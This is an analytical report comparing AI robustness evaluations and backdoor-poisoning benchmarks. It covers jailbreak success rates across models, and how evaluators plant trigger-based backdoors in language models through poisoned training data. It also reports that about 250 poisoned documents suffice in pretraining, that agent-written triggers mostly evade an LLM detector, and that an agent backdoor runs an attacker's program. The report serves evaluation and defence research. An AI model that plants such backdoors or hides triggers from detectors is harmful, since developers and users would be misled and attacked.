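Published robustness scores for the same model can confirm or contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity, and most public evaluations don't. When they do, a company choosing an assistant can trust similar scores from different organisations using separate methods more than any single test.

### How the main public evaluations work

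Four evaluations have public results for dozens of models each. Gray Swan, a security company, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). MLCommons runs the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, and *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes its draft version, v0.5. Stanford released HELM Safety in November 2024.

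| Evaluation | Requests and attacks | Headline result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Private requests about chemical or biological weapons, with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks | Chance of a break within one attempt | 54 |
| Artificial Analysis | Four public tests and one adversarial test of its own | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 56 |
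| AILuminate v0.5 | 1,200 public requests, each rewritten with every attack tactic | Fall in the share of safe responses, and a grade | 39 |
| HELM Safety | Five public tests, with no new attacks | One score per test | 24 at launch, later 81 |

Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, in which participants attack unnamed models for prizes. In November 2026 it reported break rates for chemical weapons of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, in the same order. By the formula for two separate samples, detecting the chemical weapons gap between Astra and Gemini would take about 290 independent attempts per model, while detecting the gap between Astra and Sol would take about 3,500. All these rates are for a single attempt. If every request were equally hard, five attempts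 would raise Gemini's chemical weapons rate from 5.7% to 25%.

The Safety Index rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and also for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If, for example, refusals counted twice as much, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7, while one that refuses 92% and answers 95% would score 93. A test that counts only successful attacks would rank the first model higher.

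AILuminate reports a "Resilience Gap", the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. Across the 39 models, all open and anonymous, the share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, and 35 models received a lower grade on the benchmark.

The judge's errors make those percentages hard to interpret. On 921 labelled items rewritten with the same attack tactics, it missed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the estimated unsafe rate under attack from 39.9% to about 19%. For the plain requests, the same correction gives −18%, which is impossible, so the judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of safe responses to those requests. Some of the 19.8-point gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues accept that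 the judge is not accurate enough for a full release, but argue that it is stable enough to support broad grades. Version 1.0, released in 2026, uses several judges instead of one.

The grades also depend on a reference model. A model is graded Good if its rate of unsafe responses is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's rate. A model that gives unsafe responses 28% of the time is Good if the reference model's rate is 20%, but only Fair if it is 12%. Two evaluators with identical data could therefore give different grades if they used different reference models.

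### One benchmark name, two tests

Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety to make developers' results comparable. They found that 16 of the 24 models they surveyed had no full, current result on any of their five chosen tests. Only Anthropic's models had full results on a set of attacks that Anthropic had collected. The team ran all five tests on all 24 models itself, using one procedure.

HELM doesn't always follow a benchmark's original procedure. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench around attacks, but HELM sends the requests without any attack and uses a different judge. Its "HarmBench score" therefore measures ordinary refusals, rather than resistance to attack as the original score does.

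Refusal rates can differ greatly between direct requests and attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that the model refused almost every direct request but almost none under the most effective attack.

HELM also changed the Anthropic set. According to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page in a collection of benchmark results, the original data record people attacking Anthropic's models in conversation, and HELM turns the transcripts into a fixed list of prompts for other models. The attacks therefore no longer adapt to a model's replies, as the original attackers could.

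### What happens to a blocked prompt

Commercial services sometimes block a prompt before the model receives it, and evaluators count these prompts differently. Scale Labs, which publishes results for FORTRESS, gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero. In its own comparison of models, the cloud company Ubicloud leaves blocked prompts out of the denominator and reports them separately.

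Suppose evaluators send 100 harmful prompts to a service. A filter blocks 60, and the model complies with 10 of the other 40. If the evaluators count every blocked prompt as a failed attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10/100, or 10%. If they exclude blocked prompts, it is 10/40, or 25%. The first figure measures the whole service, while the second measures the model only on the prompts that reach it. The second figure can still differ from the model's ASR without the filter, because the filter may have removed the prompts the model was most likely to comply with.

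Scale's rule also doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, even though the user gets no answer. A filter that blocks harmless prompts along with harmful ones can therefore improve a service's harm score without worsening its over-refusal score.

The Safety Index tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A difference in score between a closed and an open model may therefore come entirely from the classifiers, so it can't show which developer trained its model better.

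### Comparing results for the same developers

Few of the published scores in this report allow a direct comparison of two evaluators' results for the same model, so the following table compares developers instead. Each row compares one of Google's models with models from OpenAI or Anthropic that the same evaluator tested.

| Evaluator and measure | Google | OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, ASR in multi-turn attacks | Gemini 3 Pro: over 54% | GPT-5.4: 24.68%; Claude Opus 4.5: 11.16% |
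| Timm and colleagues, cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $278 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5: none found |
| Gray Swan, break rate for chemical weapons | Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% |
| He and Zharmagambetov, prompt injections per attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |

Google's model did worse in every row, although the evaluators used different attacks, judges and versions. That is reasonable evidence of a lasting difference between the developers. The rows don't show how large the difference is, because no two use the same unit.

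Only Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both evaluations. Cisco's rate of 11.16% is for jailbreaks by a user over several messages. The other rate, 0.5%, is the share of all prompt injection attempts that succeeded in a competition among many people of varying skill. Because the two rates measure different attacks, they don't conflict, and neither can be used to check the other. A rank correlation is impossible with only one model in common.

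Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis cover enough models for a useful correlation if their lists largely overlap. The fairest comparison would be between Gray Swan's break rates and only the adversarial part of the Safety Index, because the full index also measures willingness to answer harmless questions.

Developers' own figures are even harder to place in such a table, because developers choose the tests and often compare a new model with its predecessor. They publish these results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A reader who learns there that a model is twice as robust as the last one still can't tell how it compares with a competitor's.

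### Three answers about biological weapons

Evaluators can get seemingly contradictory results on the same subject because they ask different questions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cisco's researchers got major chatbots to give information about biological weapons within five turns. No model was fully resistant, and success rates reached 88%. Two days later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any field, including biology.

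FAR.AI required one fixed attack to work on at least 75% of the biology requests. Cisco's testers could continue a conversation for up to five turns. A model might comply in many conversations, each for a different reason, without any single attack working on 75% of requests, so both results could be correct for the same model. Cisco's test is more relevant to someone worried about a persistent individual with one question, while FAR.AI's is more relevant to someone worried about reusable jailbreaks that spread online.

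*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on a third approach, used by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It reports that GAO staff ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using two scenarios, and that the chatbots refused at first but later gave information that GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to give a meaningful success rate or ranking, but they show that ordinary conversations with deployed services can elicit such information. A low ASR or the absence of a universal jailbreak doesn't rule this out.

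### Do safety benchmarks rank models alike?

Different units wouldn't matter much if the tests put models in the same order. Two studies of agents suggest that they often don't.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The result was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement at all. For m rankings, W converts to an average rank correlation between pairs:

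average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With m = 4 and W = 0.10, this is −0.2. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (score 0.74), but the safest on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark (0.40).

Those two benchmarks test different things, and a model that readily obeys its user may still ignore instructions hidden in an email. The ranks are also noisy. With 50 cases, a rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%, so Grok 4.20's first place on AgentDojo may be partly due to chance.

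*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. It also shows that comparing only a few models can be misleading. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it used, tests whether models can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Across seven models, the correlation between correctly recognising safe records and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models it was +0.02.

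Chance can easily produce the first figure. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their rank correlation has a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

The standard deviation of the correlation is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18, so a correlation of −0.64 on seven models is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. With 54 models, the standard deviation would be 0.14, so the long lists kept by Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis would be valuable for this purpose.

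The R-Judge measure is also flawed because a model that calls every record safe gets a perfect score. A low correlation between this measure and AgentHarm therefore doesn't show that robustness itself is hard to measure consistently.

Unreliable tests lower a correlation too. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, each between 0 and 1, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

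Two tests of the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.6, would have a correlation of only 0.6. A median correlation of 0.22 is too low for noise of this size alone to explain. Evaluators can estimate how much noise contributes by running each benchmark twice and comparing the results.

Rankings agree more closely when the tests measure similar things, at least for models near the top and bottom. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five sets of harmful requests on 13 models and ranked the models under each combination of request set and scoring method. The standard deviation of the rank was at most 0.78 for the six most stable models, but between 1.30 and 2.57 for the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5. One finance model, WiroAI-Finance, moved across nine of the 13 positions.

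So a buyer can probably rely on a single one of these benchmarks to identify a clearly unsafe model. Choosing between two mid-ranked models is harder, and that is what most buyers would use a ranking for. The three least stable models had all been trained further for finance or medicine, so companies that adapt a model to their own field have particular reason to use more than one test.

### Testing another organisation's models

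In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the services that customers use.

Having companies test each other's models removes one source of bias, because a company has little reason to be gentle with a competitor's model, but it may be too harsh instead. A developer has also spent months fixing the failures that its own tests reveal, so its models have an advantage on those tests. If each company's models did better on its own tests, this advantage could be the reason, even if both companies tested fairly. To find out whether the companies reach the same result, each would have to run both sets of tests on both sets of models.

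The US and UK government institutes worked together more closely when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and published a joint report. Pooling skills and access probably makes a test more thorough, but a joint report doesn't show whether the institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately. To show that, each institute would need to record its results before seeing the other's.

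The UK institute also worked with the company Gray Swan on the competition with 1.8 million attempts. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the 22 models stayed anonymous during the competition. Anonymity prevents participants from going easier on a developer they like, though it can't fully hide a model with a recognisable style.

### Who runs the tests

Most evaluators have some financial connection with the companies they assess. Gray Swan's published results include a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled with Cygnet, one of Gray Swan's own products. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a log of changes, and invites reports of errors, but it keeps its test items private, so outsiders cannot check their quality.

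Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, to write the risk categories behind its index. Its other partners include Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes the consortium as a non-profit with sponsors, and lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the organisations in its working group.

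Because of these connections, agreement between, for example, Gray Swan and the Safety Index would be weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never worked together. The connections don't show that any score is wrong, and a benchmark written without developers might be worse, because developers know a lot about how their models fail.

### What another team needs to repeat a test

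Goel and colleagues list the records a company should keep for auditors. These include the versions of the benchmark and judge, the random seeds, the hardware and software, and a log of every prompt and response with the time, model version and attack settings. The log contains hashes, which reveal whether anyone has changed an entry.

Another team could use these records to rerun most tests of an open model. Comparing evaluators requires more information, and omitting any of it can greatly change the result.

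| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, reasoning setting and route of access | One reasoning setting moved a model's ASR by almost 45 points in Cisco's tests |
| The number of blocked prompts and the rule for counting them | The same responses give an ASR of 10% or 25% in the example above |
| Attempts per request, including failed ones | Five responses instead of one raised DeepInception's success rate from 32% to 66% |
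| The judge's error rates on each target model | Two equally safe models can appear 14 points apart |
| A verdict for every response | Readers cannot calculate a best-of-K rate or a paired significance test |

AILuminate's own draft release does not meet this standard for outsiders. The 1,200 requests are public, but Goel and colleagues did not name the models or the attack tactics. Withholding the tactics was reasonable, because publishing the most effective ones would help attackers. But they found that the result depends critically on which tactics a benchmark includes. The most effective tactics greatly reduced the share of safe responses, while the weakest made almost no difference. Because the score weights all tactics equally, another team using the same requests but different tactics might report a much larger or smaller gap.

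Evaluators can keep their prompts secret and still let another team check their results. The second team could send its models to the first, or run the private test under a confidentiality agreement. For a closed model, both teams should test within a few days of each other, since the developer may change the service in between.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

Sharing a protocol is the quickest way to make evaluators agree. If ten organisations used AILuminate's requests, tactics and draft judge, their scores for an open model would probably be within a few points of each other, but the judge's errors would affect every score.

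If the ten organisations each invented a test, the judges' mistakes would be less likely to coincide, so doing well on all ten would be stronger evidence in a model's favour. But when the scores differed, nobody would know whether the requests, the attacks or the judge caused the difference. Evaluators can separate these causes by exchanging one part at a time. One team could score another's saved responses with its own judge, which would show how much of the gap comes from judging without requiring new attacks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used the same principle when they crossed sets of requests with scoring methods.

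Evaluators could also use a statistical model to place results from different tests on one scale. Stanford AIMS does this within a single test, fitting a Rasch model to HELM's results for 81 models on 400 HarmBench requests. It gives each model a strength θ and each request a difficulty z:

probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

If two evaluators had tested some of the same models, those models could link the two scales, much as examination boards use shared questions to compare exams from different years. The method can't give a finite strength to a model that gets the same verdict on every request, as one of the 81 models did.

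It also assumes that a stronger model is more likely to respond safely to every request. That may be roughly true of plain requests, but it fails when different attacks work on different models. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the best attack on GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, which had a different weakness. A single score per model can't describe such results, so evaluators would need a separate scale for each kind of attack.

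## How backdoor benchmarks plant a backdoor, and how real poisoning differs

Evaluators usually plant the backdoors they test, so their results depend on how they made the backdoored model as well as how they tested it. Two teams used an attack of the same name on the same small Llama model and reported success rates of 44% and 88%.

### Making a test backdoor

Suppose evaluators want a version of the bookshop assistant that recommends one publisher's books whenever a customer mentions an umbrella. The word "umbrella" is the trigger, and the biased recommendation is the target behaviour. The evaluators collect 1,000 ordinary questions with good answers. In 100 of these pairs, they add the word "umbrella" to the question and a recommendation for the publisher's books to the answer. They train the assistant on all 1,000 pairs, then ask it new questions with and without the trigger and count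 the biased recommendations.

Li and colleagues followed these steps in BackdoorLLM. To plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they fine-tuned each model (trained the finished model further) on 400 AdvBench requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, and 400 with no trigger and a safe answer. They then tested it on AdvBench's other 120 requests.

Poisoned examples made up half of this training data, a far larger share than an outsider could realistically add to a company's data. AdvBench also contains so many similar requests that many of the 120 test requests probably resemble ones in the training data. The success rates may therefore be higher than they would be on unfamiliar requests.

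### Three measures that belong together

To tell a backdoor from general misbehaviour, evaluators need to measure the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the trigger, as well as the model's ordinary ability, such as its accuracy on normal questions. The table lists the refusal result given earlier and three others from BackdoorLLM and *ELBA-Bench*, a larger benchmark by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025).

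| Test | ASR with the trigger | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, refusing requests | 91.5% | 0.5% refusals without the trigger |
| Llama 3 8B, writing biased text | 99.66% | 99.55% biased text without the trigger |
| Llama 2 13B, sorting text messages into two classes | 100% | 50% ordinary accuracy |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 99.2% | Ordinary accuracy fell from 88.5% to 0.9% |

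Only the refusal test produced a convincing backdoor, although it has the lowest ASR of the four. In the biased-text test, the trigger made almost no difference. A model would get the same text-message result by giving every message the attacker's chosen label, if half the messages really had that label. In the mathematics test, the attacker poisoned all eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model got nearly every ordinary question wrong. Liu and colleagues saw similar losses on this set of problems and attribute them to the lack of clean examples.

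A high ASR may partly reflect the original model's behaviour, as with Mistral 7B's compliance with harmful requests. In BackdoorLLM's film review classification test, Llama 2 7B chose the attacker's label about 54% of the time with the trigger present even before the backdoor was added, because that label was correct for many of the reviews. The backdoor raised this to 100%, an increase of about 46 points.

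Another useful check is the false trigger rate, which ELBA-Bench reports. It measures how often text similar to the trigger also sets off the backdoor. One attack on Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 100% on a set of Twitter messages and left the model with 92.5% ordinary accuracy, but the backdoor was imprecise, because false triggers activated it 99% of the time. If "raincoat" and "sunshade" had the same effect as "umbrella", the bookshop would notice the problem much sooner.

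### Where BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench disagree

BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks of four types in more than 200 experiments. Data poisoning changes the training examples. Weight poisoning edits the trained model's weights directly and needs only about 13 to 23 examples. Hidden-state attacks alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Chain-of-thought attacks put faulty worked examples into the prompt, as in the mathematics test. They leave the model unchanged, so they are closer to prompt injections than to backdoors.

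ELBA-Bench covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments. Seven of the attacks fine-tune the model, and the other five work through the prompt or documents that the model looks up. Its developers left out poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. They argue that attackers could rarely reach that data.

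BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench both found that no single kind of trigger worked best for every task, and that models that were better at mathematics were easier to mislead with faulty worked examples. But their results for particular attacks can differ widely. BadNets, which uses a single rare word as the trigger, made Llama 2 7B mislabel film reviews 100% of the time in BackdoorLLM and 51.5% in ELBA-Bench.

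The 51.5% probably means the backdoor failed completely. A model that ignored the trigger would still choose the attacker's label about half the time with two labels, 25% with four, and 7% with fourteen. ELBA-Bench reported similar rates for BadNets on this model, with 51.5% and 54.0% on two tasks with two labels, 27.4% on one with four, and 7.9% on one with fourteen. But the same attack reached 99% on the Twitter messages.

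The results for harmful requests differ too. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three of the same backdoors before testing a way to remove them. The table compares the ASRs on Llama 2 7B. The ranges come from putting the trigger at the start, middle or end of the request.

| Attack | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench | Li, Han and colleagues |
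|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a rare word) | 87.9% | 44.0% | 56–70% |
| VPI (a phrase about a topic) | 81.8% | 14.8% | 18–66% |
| Sleeper (a phrase about a date) | 82.8% | Not tested | 64–66% |

The teams used different amounts of training data. Li, Han and colleagues trained on 50 requests from JailbreakBench and tested on another 50, which leaves less room for near-duplicates than AdvBench does. Having fewer near-duplicates cannot explain why ELBA-Bench's figures are the lowest, because it also used AdvBench. Differences in training settings and judges may account for some of the gap, but nobody has tested them one at a time.

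On Mistral 7B, BadNets has nearly the same ASR in BackdoorLLM (89.8%) and ELBA-Bench (90.5%), but the backdoor is weak in the first and very precise in the second. Without the trigger, BackdoorLLM's poisoned model still complied with 57.9% of harmful requests, while ELBA-Bench's refused 99% of them. ELBA-Bench describes the 99% as the refusal rate on poisoned inputs, but a model cannot refuse 99% of the same requests and comply with 90.5%, so the figure must refer to requests without the trigger.

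Both papers also appear to contain copying errors. In ELBA-Bench's question-answering results, all 12 figures for Vicuna 13B are identical to those for Vicuna 33B. A later version of BackdoorLLM tests seven defences, and its five "no defence" figures for harmful requests are the same as its figures for film reviews. The correct average for harmful requests without a defence is apparently 84%, not 96%, and against that baseline most of the defences no longer appear to help.

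### How the trigger, target and training change the result

BackdoorLLM includes a test in which the trigger should make a model write negatively about a subject. On Llama 2 7B, the ASR ranged from 5% with the date phrase to 65% with the rare word. The topic phrase succeeded 14% of the time on that model but 82% on Llama 2 13B. When the trigger was meant to cause refusals, the date phrase succeeded 55% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 93% on Llama 2 13B, but only 45% on Llama 3 8B. An evaluator who tested only one trigger on one model could therefore conclude that backdoors are easy or hard to plant, depending on which trigger and model they chose.

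Subtle triggers can be harder to plant. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to add a link to their answers when a question was in a certain writing style. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary poisoned training gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.5% when the trigger was a fixed sentence, but only 1.5% to 11% for five of the six styles. The link is a small part of a long answer, so getting it wrong adds little to the total training error. Giving the link extra weight in training raised the ASR for one style by 83 percentage points, but an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's data cannot make that change.

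The position of the trigger can also matter. In tests by Li, Han and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, the topic phrase worked on 33 of 50 requests when placed at the start and 9 of 50 when placed at the end, although they conclude that position has little effect. They also found that variants of the trigger words could set off the backdoors, so testing only the exact trigger would miss other inputs that activate them.

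Some target behaviours are easier to teach than others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an earlier attack for two target behaviours, using 10% poisoned data and the same training settings for both. The models refused unnecessarily in 24% to 27% of cases, but inserted the attacker's content in only 4% to 7.4%. A refusal can be much the same each time, whereas inserted content has to fit many different answers.

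Model size has no consistent effect either. In BackdoorLLM, directly editing the weights worked almost perfectly on two models with 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters but much less well on models with 7 and 8 billion. BackdoorLLM used the original attack's settings, which its inventors had developed on a small model, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Attacks through faulty worked examples were generally more effective on larger models. The fine-tuning study found no clear trend between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

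### Backdoors made by AI agents

Writing poisoned examples by hand limits how many backdoors a benchmark can include. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates the work with an AI agent. The agent proposes a trigger that suits the topic, writes the poisoned examples, and checks whether each one reads naturally. It rewrites weak examples up to three times, discards those that still fail, and then starts the fine-tuning. Creating a backdoor with 100 poisoned examples takes about 21 minutes and costs roughly 32 cents, nearly all of it for computing.

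The agent's backdoors worked about as well as handmade ones. With 200 poisoned examples, its backdoor for biased recommendations succeeded 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 95% to 99% for four handmade attacks. But its backdoor for false claims succeeded only 63% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 69% to 90% for the handmade attacks.

The main difference was that the agent's triggers were harder to spot. GPT-4 flagged 5% to 8% of the agent's poisoned prompts as suspicious, compared with nearly 100% of those with a rare word and 40% to 70% of those with subtler handmade triggers. The agent had already discarded examples that looked unnatural to a language model, which gave it an advantage when the detector was also a language model.

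The team also tried four ways of removing the backdoors. For the agent's attacks, 69% to 93% of triggered prompts still succeeded afterwards. Natural triggers explain only a little of this, because the remaining ASR for handmade backdoors averaged 76% over both tasks and all four methods, compared with 80% for the agent's.

The main results do not include how often the models showed the target behaviour without the trigger. This matters for the biased recommendations, where the trigger was an everyday term for a type of restaurant and the target was the best-known chain of that type. An unpoisoned model would probably recommend the chain fairly often. With only 10 poisoned examples, every attack on Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR between 52% and 61%, and part of these scores may come from recommendations the model would have made without poisoning. Many ordinary users would also type such a trigger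 by accident, so the attacker would have little control over when the backdoor activated.

In AutoBackdoor's test on academic peer review, the order of training mattered. Models trained only on the poisoned data hardly learned to give favourable reviews when the trigger appeared, even when half the examples were poisoned. If the models first learned to write ordinary reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 56%. An evaluator who tried only training directly on the poisoned data might have concluded that this task was safe.

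### Counting documents instead of percentages

All these benchmarks mix poisoned examples into a small fine-tuning set. Until recently, researchers studying pretraining also described poison as a percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so a fixed percentage implies that an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned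 documents at random points in the training data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

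The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. That is 5% to 9% of the smaller dataset but less than 0.1% of the larger one. For a backdoor that makes Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, the team fitted the formula

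ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so the slow growth is more reliable than the exact numbers.

A poisoning percentage also depends on which data it is measured against. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an ASR above 90% after poisoning 2% of a model's 4,500 refusal examples. The attacker needed to change about 90 examples, which is under 0.4% of all 24,500 training examples. For the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly's experiment, poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. Readers can judge how hard an attack would be only if researchers report both the number of poisoned examples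 and the size of the dataset.

The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only while other conditions stay the same. When the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch of training data also made each one less effective. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to these models and this training method, and a company that trains differently might be more or less vulnerable.

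The target behaviour in the largest experiment, producing gibberish, was also very simple. An attacker would gain more from a model that leaks data or writes insecure code, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether such behaviours need more poisoned documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models. Still, the attacker needed no extra documents when the amount of clean text grew twentyfold, which removes the main reason for thinking that large datasets protect large models.

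### Whether a backdoor survives further training

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor planted in web text has to survive this stage to reach users, so a test that stops after pretraining doesn't show whether it would.

Souly and colleagues found that further training often weakened or removed their backdoors. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. On Pythia 6.9B, an open model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples nearly eliminated a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning.

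Earlier evidence was mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four target behaviours. Three, including gibberish and prompt leaking, measurably survived later training. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, mostly did not. Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning.

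*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* tested a published claim that one kind of backdoor generally survives renewed safety training. That claim was based on tests of only one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. On other models, survival seemed to depend on the model family and on how much safety training the model had already received, so the claim needed heavy qualification.

The strongest evidence for survival comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

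The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt included the command.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
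|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so differences in the amount of data do not explain the increase with size. In control tests, clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The poisoned models' ordinary abilities were about the same as those of clean models.

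However, the 92.7% is a best-of-32 rate, and judging from that figure alone, a single attempt could succeed as little as 8% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts are appropriate because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This argument is reasonable when the trigger is a file path that appears in daily work, but a rare string would give the attacker fewer chances because someone has to plant it each time.

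The backdoor was also barely visible right after pretraining. It appeared once the model had learned the format of conversations with users and remained through two more stages of training. Testing only the pretrained model would have understated the danger here, whereas it would have exaggerated the danger in Souly's experiments.

These results may differ because the later training taught different things. Souly's team trained the models to do the opposite of the hidden behaviour, as ordinary safety training does when a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. Hu's team trained its agents to use a computer, and nothing in that training contradicted the association between the file path and the command. If this explanation is right, safety training offers little protection against hidden behaviours that its designers have not thought of.

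The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues report that the largest model still sometimes ran the command when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens and close to Souly's total. This result is less certain because they trained each model only once with these smaller amounts of poison.

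### Who could plant a backdoor

A realistic test depends on who the attacker is, because different attackers control different parts of the training.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | A realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who publishes web pages | A few documents among billions | A fixed number of poisoned documents, then all the developer's later training |
| A contractor who supplies training examples | Perhaps a few hundred examples | A fixed number of examples, with the developer's own settings |
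| Someone who shares a modified open model | All the data, settings and weights | Any share of poison, then whatever training the user adds |
| An employee of the developer | Possibly data, settings or weights | Depends on the employee's access and on internal checks |

The benchmarks mostly fit an attacker who shares a modified model. Li and colleagues describe this as a realistic case for BackdoorLLM because anyone can train a backdoored model at home and upload it to a public site. Such an attacker can poison half the data or change the training method, as Wei and colleagues did. The same settings would greatly exaggerate what a contractor or the author of a web page could achieve.

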